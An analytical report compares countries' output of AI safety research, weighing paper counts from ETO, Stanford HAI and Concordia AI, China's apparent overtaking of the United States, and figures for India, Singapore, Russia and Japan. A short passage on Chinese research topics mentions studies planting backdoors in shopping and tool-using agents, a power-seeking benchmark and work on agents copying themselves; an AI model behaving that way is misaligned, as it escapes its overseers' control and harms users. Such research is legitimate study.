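Two imaginary papers show how the definitions work. In one, engineers test whether a self-driving car still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it, and propose a way to make the car's vision system more robust. In the other, a legal scholar argues in a law review that manufacturers should pay for the damage their robots cause. Both papers are about preventing harm from AI, but hardly any dataset would include both.

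| Dataset | Stop-sign paper | Robot liability article |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, AI safety | Yes | Probably not |
| Silva, AI safety | No | Probably not |
| Shrestha and colleagues, AI bias | No | Only if the harm is discrimination |
| Kim and colleagues, AI governance | No | Only if it matches a category such as workers |
| *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence*, AGI | No | Only if it uses a term such as "strong AI" |
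| Koundouri and colleagues, AI law | No | Very probably |

ETO's definition includes robustness to malicious inputs, and ETO assumes that the makers of a self-driving car don't intend it to kill people, even if they never say so. The stop-sign paper qualifies on both points. A paper that only reported a more accurate sign detector would probably not qualify, because ETO excludes general improvements in accuracy and is less likely to count papers that stress benchmark scores. Many papers do some of each, and the classifier labels them by whether safety is the main subject, based on a few sentences.

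*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses a language model to judge papers and has the same difficulty. It calls the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability and fairness inherently fuzzy, and publishes the model's reasoning for each paper so that readers can check it.

Whether to count papers like the stop-sign one affects the ranking because China publishes so many of them. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, a page whose topic includes such attacks, counts 8,984 articles from China and 6,064 from the United States. Chinese output on this topic doubled between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. ETO also puts China slightly ahead in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, with 19% of articles compared with 18% for the United States.

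By ETO's counts, China has published more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety as a whole. At least 2,212 of the adversarial articles must fall outside the safety count, even though ETO's definition of AI safety lists adversarial inputs among its first topics. Many may belong outside the count, since researchers also use adversarial methods to generate images or make models more accurate. Others may be safety papers that the classifier missed. Someone who thinks of AI safety mainly as defending models against attack would use the adversarial count and conclude that China leads the field.

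ETO would probably exclude the liability article for a different reason. It includes research on governance measures that directly affect how a deployed system behaves, such as training its users. But it considers most public-policy research too indirect, because that research tries to change the incentives of other people, who may then build safer systems. An article on who should pay for accidents fits that description closely. ETO would be more likely to include an article by the same scholar that set out a procedure for supervising robots on a hospital ward.

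In Kim and colleagues' data, whether an article is counted would depend on its wording. An article about care robots for elderly patients would match the search if it also mentioned AI and regulation, while an otherwise identical article about delivery robots might match none of the categories. The AGI search could pick up either article if it discussed whether a "strong AI" should itself be liable. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* did find terms such as "robot rights", "contract law" and "legal personalities" among its papers from 2021. A country whose scholars write mainly about liability could therefore rank high in AI law, appear occasionally in AGI, and contribute almost nothing to ETO's count of AI safety research.

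## The rise of China

China published far less AI safety research in total than the United States from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO, but the gap was closing quickly. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 Chinese institutions published twice as many responsible AI papers at leading conferences as American institutions did. In 2024, American institutions had published more than twice as many as Chinese ones. China has clearly gained ground, but such a large reversal in a single year needs checking.

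### AI research as a whole

Chinese institutions publish more AI papers than those of any other country. Stanford HAI, which counts English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, puts China's share of the world's AI papers in 2024 at 17.8%, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. By the same count, the world's annual output of AI papers grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024.

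These shares are all too low, because 39.3% of the papers have no known country. If those papers are distributed like the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. The unknown portion jumped in 2024, probably because the metadata changed, so missing affiliations may explain part of the American share's three-point fall that year. The count also leaves out papers in Chinese, which would raise China's share further.

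China also leads in citations, with 20.6% of the 2024 total against 12.6% for the United States. The United States still leads narrowly among the most-cited AI papers. It contributed to 64 of the top 100 papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. Nearly all of China's gain came in 2024, so it could shrink as that year's papers collect more citations.

### Whether safety research followed

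Safety research also grew quickly, though from a low base. In ETO's data, Chinese output rose much faster than American output between 2019 and 2024. If each grew at a steady rate, ETO's totals imply about 2,500 American articles and 2,100 Chinese ones in 2024, and China would have overtaken the United States in 2025. Growth is rarely that steady, so that date could easily be off by a year or two.

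The trend is similar for a much narrower kind of research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counts papers on "frontier" AI safety, which covers large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. It reports an average of nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months before its publication in May, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that.

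Concordia AI's count includes preprints and requires a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It leaves out safety research on smaller models, so some of the increase may have come from safety researchers who switched to large models after ChatGPT was released. At 15 a month, China would publish 180 frontier safety papers a year, less than a tenth of the rough 2024 estimate based on ETO's much broader definition.

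It is harder to tell whether China has also risen in governance research. Kim and colleagues found China close behind the United States in papers on high-risk uses of AI, and Koundouri and colleagues found the same for AI law. But neither study gives yearly figures for each country, so China could have caught up recently or been near the top for a long time.

### The reversal in the AI Index

The most dramatic figures come from Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers at six conferences. AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS cover AI or machine learning in general, while FAccT and AIES specialise in fairness and AI ethics.

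After a keyword search and checks, Stanford HAI sorted the remaining papers into four groups: fairness, privacy, transparency and security. A paper can belong to several groups but counts only once in the total.

The search found 1,521 papers for 2025, 19% more than for 2024. Of these, 812 were from China and 394 from the United States. For 2024, Stanford HAI gives 322 papers from China and 788 from the United States. An earlier edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), gave 268 and 669. The table combines the two editions. Its first row covers 2019 to 2023 and was calculated by subtracting Reuel's 2024 figures from her totals for 2019 to 2024.

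| Papers from | Edition | All papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 2025 | 3,150 | 2,489 (79%) | 832 (26%) |
| 2024 | 2025 | 1,278 | 669 (52%) | 268 (21%) |
| 2024 | 2026 | 1,278 | 788 (62%) | 322 (25%) |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1,521 | 394 (26%) | 812 (53%) |

The revision of the 2024 figures raised the American count by 18% and the Chinese count by 20%. The total stayed at 1,278, as did the numbers for the four subject groups, so the papers are presumably the same and only the countries assigned to them changed. Perhaps the team identified affiliations that were missing the first time. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the revision, and its appendix explains how the team selected papers but not how it assigned them to countries.

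Revisions of this size wouldn't undo the reversal. If both 2025 figures later rose by a fifth, China would still have twice as many papers as the United States.

#### The case for a real shift

Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations. That lead is fairly weak support, since China already led on both in 2024, when the United States still had more than twice as many responsible AI papers as China. ETO's trend is better evidence because it comes from a different method and a much larger set of papers, and it suggests that China would overtake the United States in safety research at about this time.

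The subject matter also suits China. Security and safety is now the largest of the four groups, with 641 papers, up 23% in a year. Its keywords include "adversarial attack" and "threat detection", and China leads in adversarial machine learning, according to ETO's data. As more of the field's research deals with attacks on language models and defences against them, China's share should rise.

Counts also rose elsewhere in the region. Hong Kong, which is counted separately, went from 46 papers in Reuel's figures for 2024 to 98 in 2025, and Singapore's count rose even more steeply. An error in only the Chinese and American figures wouldn't explain these increases.

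Finally, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. This should reduce American output over time. But the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and a drop in arrivals can't halve the output of the people already there within a year.

#### The case for an error

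The size of the change is the main reason for doubt. The United States had 2.4 times as many papers as China in 2024 and about half as many in 2025, so the ratio fell by a factor of about five in one year. At the rate the ratio changed in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, a fall that large would take about eight years.

China's gain of 490 papers is also twice the whole field's growth of 243. Even if every additional paper had a Chinese author, China would have needed about 250 more from within the previous year's total. The number of papers without an American author would also have risen from 490 to 1,127.

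Research on fairness provides another check. Shrestha and colleagues found an American author on 56% of papers about AI bias. If the same share held for the 462 fairness papers in Stanford HAI's 2025 data, about 260 of the 394 American papers would be about fairness. That would leave about 135 American papers among the other 1,059, or 13%. The American share of fairness research may have fallen since the period they studied, but it would have to have fallen a long way for the American share of the other papers to look normal.

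The American figure for 2025 is also exactly half the figure for 2024. A spreadsheet error could produce this result, but the match is only weak evidence of an error because such coincidences do happen.

If there is an error, it probably isn't a simple swap of the two countries' labels. The highest class on Stanford HAI's world map of papers from 2019 to 2025 ends at 3,900. Adding 394 papers for 2025 to the earlier American figures gives about 3,700, whereas adding 812 would give about 4,100, which is above the map's upper limit.

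Some American affiliations may be missing, but that would normally lower the number of countries credited per paper. In Reuel's figures, that number rose. The ten leading places had 1,333 credits for 1,278 papers in 2024, or 1.04 per paper, and 1.19 per paper in 2025.

Wrong affiliations would be a better explanation. If the software took authors' details from online career histories, it could sometimes have picked the university where they first studied. Many AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees in China, so this error would count some American papers as Chinese. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody outside the team can rule it out because the method has not been published.

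The error could also be in the older figures. An American share of 79% for 2019 to 2023 is surprisingly high, even for conferences where American institutions are strong. If the earlier method counted too many papers as American, part of the fall is a correction, and the 2025 figure may be more accurate.

#### How to settle it

A recount would be easy, because conference papers normally print their authors' affiliations on the first page. Someone could read the affiliations on a random sample of 100 of the 1,521 papers. The sample would nearly always contain between 17 and 35 papers with an American author if the true American share is 26%, and between 40 and 60 if it is 50%. Repeating this for 2024 would show how much really changed in a year.

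A count of each country's accepted papers on all subjects would help too. Responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences, so a country's responsible AI total depends heavily on how many papers its researchers get accepted overall. The reversal would be believable if the total number of American papers had halved in 2025, but very hard to explain if it had barely changed. Figures for the 2026 conferences would also show whether China's lead lasts, provided Stanford HAI explains how it assigns papers to countries.

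Until then, it is most reasonable to conclude that China has roughly caught up with the United States at these conferences and may well have passed it. The two-to-one lead is much less certain.

### Universities and state laboratories

Universities produce most Chinese AI research, but government institutions play an unusually large role. According to Stanford HAI's breakdown of 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, government institutions contributed 25.1% of China's publications and no more than about 13% of those from the United States. Companies contributed 18% in China and about 24% in the United States.

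Safety research has a similar pattern. In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 key groups in frontier safety, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai. Each group had a researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers, since senior researchers are usually listed last. The 11 included groups at Peking University, Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as well as at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

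The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab also qualified, and has become one of the most important producers. It accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own language models. Other large state-backed institutions, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, treat safety as one task among many.

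Independent organisations play a much smaller part in China than in the United States or Britain. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese safety research is held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of concern. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through an approved partner, and Chinese donors mostly support established causes such as health and education. People who want to work on AI safety full-time therefore have few options beyond a poorly funded PhD or a small number of jobs.

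China can publish a rapidly growing number of safety papers with few people whose whole career is in safety, because a university group that already works on language models can add a safety project without founding a new organisation. Testing whether a chatbot resists malicious prompts needs far less computing power than training one, and the group can submit the results to the same conferences as its other papers.

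Even where universities publish safety research, companies may disclose little about their own models. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 models had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by the time of release. The companies may have run tests privately, and the review has no comparable figure for American developers.

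### What Chinese groups study

The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, the protection of AI systems against attack. Concordia AI separates the two and leaves out topics such as data security, but includes the robustness of large models to adversarial attack. Stanford HAI puts safety and security in one group. Chinese researchers' work on attacks may therefore count as AI safety research under the usual Chinese term, even if a narrow English definition would exclude it.

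Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's 2024 collection. Groups studied how to make a model forget dangerous information, how to align several AI agents that work together, and whether a model's values stay the same across languages. Robustness was another strong area. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat, for example, successfully planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) in AI agents that shopped online or used software tools.

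Several groups built tests for language models. One benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab has more than 200 questions on harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and another tests whether models follow Chinese values such as harmony as well as the usual standards of harmlessness. A benchmark from Tianjin University tests for signs of power-seeking. These topics are close to those studied by Western laboratories, though the benchmark on Chinese values shows that "aligned" can mean something slightly different in China.

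Papers on interpretability were much rarer, partly because Concordia AI's collection excludes research on small models, whose inner workings researchers often study.

Concordia AI's later newsletters suggest growing interest in more extreme risks. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers papers on superalignment, the problem of controlling systems more capable than people. *AI Safety in China #23* describes research on whether AI agents can copy themselves and on making protein-design models safer. The newsletters cover only selected notable papers, so they don't measure how common this work is.

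### Policy signals

Chinese leaders have given AI safety more attention since 2023. In November of that year, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, committing to continued dialogue and research on risks from frontier AI. At the World Economic Forum in early 2025, one of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

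These signals can't have started the growth in safety papers, because China's output was already rising fast in ETO's data before 2023. They may have sustained it and influenced the choice of topics. Standards bodies are a likely channel for this influence. TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive at the group's first meeting. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, and it later published a 90-page report on that subject, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. Most paper counts would miss this report, although it is governance research.

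Official concern has limits. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of AGI but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The government's attention may be shifting, since the newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and biological risks.

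Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 at an international AI summit in France. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" is more accurate than "association". According to ChinaTalk, CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own and consists of people who already work at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government think tank and other institutions.

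So far it has mainly represented China in discussions with other countries. It hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, an event covered in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Unlike the British institute, it doesn't appear to test models itself.

CnAISDA is therefore unlikely to have added many papers directly. It also launched too late to explain the 2025 conference figures, since the submission deadlines for most of the six conferences had already passed. Any effect on research would show up from 2026 onwards and would be hard to separate from the work its members were already doing at their own institutions.

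## Smaller and fast-growing contributors

AI safety research is also growing quickly outside China. India's annual output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, though from a much smaller base than China's. Koundouri and colleagues call India a "hotspot" for AGI papers, along with South Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey and three Nordic countries, but other data are needed to tell which of them deserve the label.

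A country has a good claim to be an emerging research hub if it does reasonably well on four tests:

- **Number of papers.** The total should be large enough that it doesn't depend on one person or one laboratory.
- **Growth.** Output should rise faster than the country's AI research as a whole.
- **Citations.** About 10% of its articles should be highly cited, which is the world average by definition.
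- **Lasting institutions.** Universities or institutes should have the staff and money to carry on when a project ends or a professor leaves.

Percentage growth is easy to misread when a country starts from a small number of articles. If output rose at a steady rate, ETO's figures imply that India published about 65 AI safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024, while the United States went from about 1,500 to 2,500. India's output grew by 1,481% and that of the United States by 66%, yet each added roughly a thousand articles to its yearly output. The percentage means almost nothing when the starting number is even smaller. An increase from 2 papers to 20 is growth of 900%, and a single new research group could account for all of it.

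Even in a worldwide count, one researcher can have almost as many publications as a whole country. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) analysed 608 publications found by searching Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". India has 27 of them, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, has 25.

### India

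India's 2,327 articles put it fifth in ETO's ranking for the whole period, but it was probably third by 2024. If each country's output had grown at a steady percentage rate, India would have published about 1,000 articles that year, Germany about 640 and the United Kingdom about 590. If each country's output had instead risen by a fixed number of articles each year, India would still have been ahead of Germany in 2024, with about 730 articles to Germany's 610.

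Part of this growth comes from the growth of Indian AI research as a whole. In *Research on artificial intelligence*, an analysis of the Dimensions database, Draux found that India went from under 4,000 AI papers a year to over 17,000 in about a decade and overtook the United Kingdom. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts India's share of the world's AI publications in 2025 at about 10%. In ETO's data, India's yearly output of AI articles roughly tripled between 2019 and 2024, while its safety output grew by a factor of 16. Safety's share of Indian AI research must therefore have grown about fivefold, from roughly 0.4% to 2%. This is a real shift towards safety, unless ETO's classifier is too quick to label recent papers as safety research.

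Indian safety articles average only 13 citations, the fewest among the ten largest producers and about half the figure for Italy, the next lowest. The average slightly understates how well India's articles are cited, as it does for China, because more than two thirds of them probably date from 2023 and 2024 and have had less time to be cited. But India's highly cited rate, which allows for age, is only 4.3%, less than half the world average. Its rate for all AI articles is only somewhat better, at 6.1%, so most of the problem isn't specific to safety.

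The same pattern appears in research that combines AI and cybersecurity. ETO counts 9,181 such articles from India, almost as many as the 9,444 from the United States. The Indian articles average 11.8 citations, compared with 31.3 for the American ones.

Where the papers appear may explain some of this. India is not among the top ten countries in Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers at six top conferences in 2025, so it had at most 29, the total for tenth-placed Italy. Most Indian safety research must therefore appear in journals and at other conferences, which fewer specialists follow.

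No Indian organisation is among the ten largest publishers of either AI safety articles or AI articles in general in ETO's data, although India ranks third in the world for AI articles. Its output is evidently spread across many universities. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute, designed as a network of existing institutions, but this is too recent to have affected these figures. India clearly meets the tests for volume and growth but fails the one for citations, and it's too early to judge its institutions.

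### Singapore

Singapore is nearly the opposite, with fewer safety articles but more highly cited ones. It ranks seventh in the world for highly cited articles, with 165. These average 227 citations each, more than those of any other leading country except the United States.

Singapore also publishes a lot for a city-state of about six million people. *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a comparison of 40 countries by two research institutes in Beijing, counted safety papers in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. It found 745 from Singapore and 784 from India, which has about 240 times the population. Singapore also came third in Stanford HAI's 2025 conference count, ahead of the United Kingdom. Its 112 papers amount to about 19 per million people, compared with about 1.2 for the United States. There are good reasons to doubt the American figure for that year, but even if it were doubled,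 Singapore's rate would be far higher.

Universities produced most of Singapore's highly cited safety articles. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the 165, and it ranks seventh in the world for highly cited AI articles of all kinds. Singapore's safety research seems to have come largely from very strong AI departments where some researchers took up safety.

In 2022 Singapore's government funded a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with about S$50 million for research in areas including privacy technology and trustworthy AI. In May 2024 it designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute, so the institute started with researchers already in place. Singapore has also been active in diplomacy, taking part in eight of the ten international agreements, meetings and statements on AI safety that the *Global Index* tracks. Only the United States,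 Canada and the United Kingdom took part in more.

The best-known result of that diplomacy is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025 after a conference in Singapore. Researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions agreed on a list of problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. The document may influence what people study, and it gave Singapore a larger role than its size alone would. But it can't explain the paper counts, because ETO's data end in 2024, and even the institute had existed for only a few months by then.

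Singapore publishes a lot for its size, its papers are well cited, and it has strong institutions. Its growth is harder to establish because ETO publishes no figure for it, and the steep rise in Stanford HAI's count comes from the same 2025 data that look doubtful for the United States. Concentration is also a risk. Nanyang accounts for 10 of Singapore's 17 papers in the sample that Azmi and colleagues studied, so a change of priorities there would noticeably affect the national total.

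### Russia and AI law

The Athens team ranks Russia higher still, among the leaders in both AI law and AGI, though it doesn't call Russia a hotspot. But Russia is outside ETO's top ten for AI safety and for AI in general, outside the top 20 in Azmi and colleagues' sample, and outside the top four in Kim and colleagues' governance count.

The most likely explanation is that Russian legal scholars publish a great deal about AI, mostly in Russian journals. Melekh, Averyanov and Gurtov (2023), writing in *Economics and Management*, compared two groups of Russian AI papers from 2021. Social science made up only 2% of the papers in high-ranked international journals and conferences, but 69% of those in journals from the top category of the Russian Science Citation Index, the national database. The researchers describe the social science papers in the Russian journals as covering the legal and ethical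 questions of AI.

The 69% figure probably overstates how much of the research is about law, because social science normally includes economics and education. When the team sorted the same domestic papers by topic, only 34% came under responsible AI, which covers ethics, philosophy, law and security.

Even so, the numbers are large enough to explain Russia's rank. In 2021, domestic journals of every category in the index published 1,896 AI papers, and 22% of them came under responsible AI. That is about 400 papers in one year, while the Athens dataset on AI law has 1,639 for the whole world over 45 years. Far from all of the 400 would be about law, but if OpenAlex lists a good part of them, a few years of such output would put Russia near the top.

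OpenAlex probably lists many of them, because it takes a large share of its records from Crossref, a registry that issues DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly publications. Russian law journals often supply a DOI and an English title for an article written in Russian. *The role and place of law in the battle for artificial intelligence* cites several examples, including a 2025 article from the journal *Gaps in Russian Legislation* on access to data for training chatbots. An English keyword search could find that article even though few people outside Russia could read it.

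Russian academics also have strong incentives to publish at home. According to Melekh and colleagues, candidates for Russia's two research degrees need papers in domestic journals. In response to sanctions, Russia now uses the top category of domestic journals in its research statistics instead of high-ranked international ones.

The interest in law goes back several years. Lavrik (2024), in *Analysis of Russian Document Flow on the Topic "Artificial Intelligence" in the 21st Century*, found that law became one of the five most common subjects of AI documents in the national index in 2018, and that the number of these documents rose from 1,081 in 2016 to 8,066 in 2023. Three of the ten most cited Russian works on AI are about law. Philosophy was among the top five subjects in 18 of the 23 years studied, which might help explain why Russia ranks high in AGI research, where much of the literature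 is philosophical.

The number of Russian AI papers is a poor guide to their quality. The journals with the most AI papers in Lavrik's lists include *Student Bulletin* and *Young Scientist*, so the totals contain a lot of work by beginners. HSE, a Moscow university, gives Russian AI papers a citation score of 3.8, which is below the world average and between Japan's 4.1 and India's 3.6.

The Athens team doesn't say which journals its Russian papers came from, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the map accurately counts what OpenAlex contains, and Russia does have a large domestic literature on AI law. But Russia's lead over other countries would partly reflect its journals' practice of supplying DOIs and English titles. Legal scholars elsewhere could write just as much and hardly appear on the map if their journals supplied neither.

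### The other hotspots

Two counts of AI safety papers cover most of the remaining countries. The *Global Index* gives separate figures for 20 of its 40 countries and combines the other 20 into a total of 1,456, an average of about 73 each. Azmi and colleagues list the top 20 countries. The table includes Brazil for comparison, although the Athens team doesn't name it as a hotspot.

| Country | *Global Index for AI Safety* | Azmi and colleagues |
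|---|---|---|
| India | 784 | 27 |
| Singapore | 745 | 17 |
| Brazil | 277 | Outside top 20 |
| Sweden | 258 | Outside top 20 |
| Saudi Arabia | 217 | Outside top 20 |
| Norway | No separate figure | 8 |
| Finland | No separate figure | 7 |
| Turkey | No separate figure | Outside top 20 |
| South Africa | No separate figure | Outside top 20 |

After India, Saudi Arabia has the best case for being a fast-growing contributor. ETO ranks it fifth in the world in AI and cybersecurity, with 1,754 articles and 826% growth. Those articles average 33.5 citations each, slightly more than articles from the United States. Saudi Arabia also ranks tenth for highly cited articles across all of AI. This is solid evidence that its research is growing, but cybersecurity overlaps only partly with AI safety, and the country's total of 217 safety papers is modest.

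The *Global Index* also reports that safety makes up 8.3% of Saudi Arabia's AI papers, second to Singapore's 9.1%. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* misreports this figure as the country's share of all AI safety research in the world. Saudi Arabia's actual share of the 40 countries' AI safety papers is about 0.7%.

If 217 papers are 8.3% of the total, DBLP has only about 2,600 Saudi AI papers, half the number that ETO counts as highly cited. DBLP evidently misses most of Saudi Arabia's applied AI research, and the small total makes the safety share look high. Unlike ETO, the index also counts privacy and data security as AI safety, so neither percentage is comparable with ETO's shares of effort.

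The Nordic countries publish a lot for their size. *AI Research Productivity* (2025), a blog post that ranks countries by AI publications per million inhabitants, lists 32 for Norway, 27 for Finland and 20 for Sweden, compared with 10 for the United States. Sweden's 258 safety papers come to about 24 per million people, close to the American figure of 27 in the same index. There are no growth figures to show whether the three countries are emerging, and small countries with good universities have long published a lot per head. The totals are also too small to rank the three, as Sweden is well ahead of Norway in one count and behind it in the other, where Norway has eight papers.

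Neither count supports calling Turkey or South Africa a hotspot. The counts don't measure AGI research, so both countries could still be hotspots for that, but in a field with about a thousand papers worldwide, a dozen would be enough to make a country stand out on a network diagram.

### Africa and Latin America

South Africa's place on the list is especially odd because the Athens team also describes Africa as lagging behind. Both can be true if South Africa produces most of Africa's small total. In the sample of Azmi and colleagues, African countries contributed about 2% of the papers (roughly 12) and Latin American countries about 1% (roughly 6). Their share of AI research in general is also small. Draux estimates that Africa, South America and most Asian countries together published under 5% of it over about a decade.

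Brazil is the main exception. It has more safety papers in the *Global Index* than Sweden or Saudi Arabia, and Draux found that its funders made over 1,200 AI research grants a year between 2012 and 2020, the seventh-highest number worldwide. By volume and sustained funding, Brazil deserves more attention than several of the countries the Athens team picked out. However, it has over 200 million people and publishes far less per head than the Nordic countries.

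A country's institutions can also be a misleading guide to its AI safety research. Argentina ranks 13th of 40 in the *Global Index*'s overall ranking of readiness for AI safety, partly because the index credits it with a national AI safety institution. That institution is a unit of the security ministry that uses AI to detect and investigate crime. It has little to do with making AI safe and is unlikely to publish research on the subject.

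Some of the gap in these regions comes from which work gets counted. *The state of AI and intellectual property* found few authors from the Global South, but it examined only English-language journals in Scopus. Governments in both regions have also done governance work that seldom becomes a journal article. UNESCO assesses how ready countries' laws and institutions are for AI, and according to Stanford HAI, most countries that have started or finished an assessment are in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and South-East Asia. The United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part.

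## Whether output in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan is low for their size

Japan has the tenth-highest number of AI safety articles in the world, according to ETO, though Koundouri and colleagues described its output as "remarkably low". Tenth place could still be a poor result, because Japan has about 124 million people and ranks sixth for AI articles of all kinds. South Korea and Taiwan are both outside the top ten. For Taiwan, this is weak evidence of low output for its size, since a country of about 23 million people can publish a lot per person and still miss the list.

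### Adjusting for size

The simplest correction is to divide by population. This shows how much a country publishes per person, but it mixes two things, namely how much AI research the country does and how much of that research concerns safety. The specialisation index isolates the second:

index = (country's safety articles ÷ world's safety articles) ÷ (country's AI articles ÷ world's AI articles)

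Japan publishes about half as many AI safety articles as would be expected from its AI output. Its 931 safety articles are 1.65% of a world total of about 56,300, a figure implied by ETO's percentages. Its 57,389 AI articles are 3.12% of a world total of about 1.84 million. The ratio of the two shares is 0.53. At the world's average rate, Japan would have published about 1,760 safety articles.

The table gives the same calculation for other countries, using ETO's counts for 2019 to 2024 and rounded populations. South Korea's and Taiwan's safety totals are unknown, but neither can be higher than Japan's, because Japan is last on the list. Taiwan's AI total also can't be higher than that of France, which is tenth with 40,424.

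| Country | AI articles per million people | Safety articles per million people | Share of effort | Specialisation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 770 | 35 | 4.5% | 1.48 |
| Germany | 790 | 31 | 3.9% | 1.27 |
| Canada | 1,080 | 36 | 3.4% | 1.10 |
| United Kingdom | 1,120 | 36 | 3.2% | 1.05 |
| France | 590 | 17 | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| Italy | 720 | 18 | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| South Korea | 920 | at most 18 | at most 1.9% | at most 0.64 |
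| Japan | 460 | 7.5 | 1.6% | 0.53 |
| China | 330 | 5 | 1.5% | 0.48 |
| India | 130 | 1.6 | 1.2% | 0.41 |
| Taiwan | at most 1,730 | at most 40 | unknown | unknown |

An index of 1 is slightly too high a standard here. The nine countries for which ETO gives both totals have a combined index of 0.81, probably because safety articles lack a recorded country more often than other AI articles do. The missing records lower the index of nearly every country, so it is safer to compare countries with each other than with 1.

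The world average also has to come from the same edition of the data. ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research in its post on the previous edition, but the current totals imply about 3%. Using the older figure would raise Japan's index to about 0.8, but would raise every other country's by the same proportion.

As a second comparison, the next table shows responsible AI papers at six leading conferences. The 2024 figures come from Reuel and the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI. Both sources list only ten places, so some entries are again upper limits.

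| Country | Papers, 2024 | Per million people | Papers, 2025 | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 2.0 | 394 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 1.0 | 103 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 55 | 1.3 | 54 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 80 | 1.0 | 68 | 0.8 |
| South Korea | at most 31 | at most 0.6 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Japan | 36 | 0.3 | at most 29 | at most 0.2 |
| Taiwan | at most 31 | at most 1.3 | at most 29 | at most 1.2 |

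Stanford HAI later revised the 2024 figures for the United States and China upwards by about a fifth. The figures for other countries may need a similar correction, but this wouldn't change the conclusion about Japan much.

### Japan

Japan publishes little AI safety research for its population and for its AI output. It has 7.5 safety articles per million people, about a quarter of Germany's 31. The gap arises because Japan publishes 58% as many AI articles per person as Germany, and the share of its AI articles that concern safety is 42% as large.

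Full counting may exaggerate the first part, because it favours countries whose researchers often write with foreign colleagues. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses fractional counting and puts Japan's share of the world's AI papers in 2025 at 3.13%, slightly above Germany's 2.82% and the United Kingdom's 2.74%. In ETO's data, Japan is behind both. The two sources also cover different years, and the 2025 figures are provisional, so the counting method explains only some of the difference. Japan would still publish fewer AI papers per person, since it has far more people than either country.

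The same paper shows that Japan's share of the world's AI papers has fallen by about two-thirds since 2005. It was 9.17% then, four times South Korea's share and well ahead of the United Kingdom's. By 2025 South Korea had almost caught up, with 2.99%. Expectations based on Japan's share in the 2000s would therefore be too high.

Classifier error probably doesn't explain the second part of the gap, the low share of effort. If the classifier's precision were the same everywhere, Japan's true share of effort would equal Britain's only if the classifier found about 40% of Japan's safety articles and the usual 80% of Britain's. Japanese papers might be somewhat harder to classify, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

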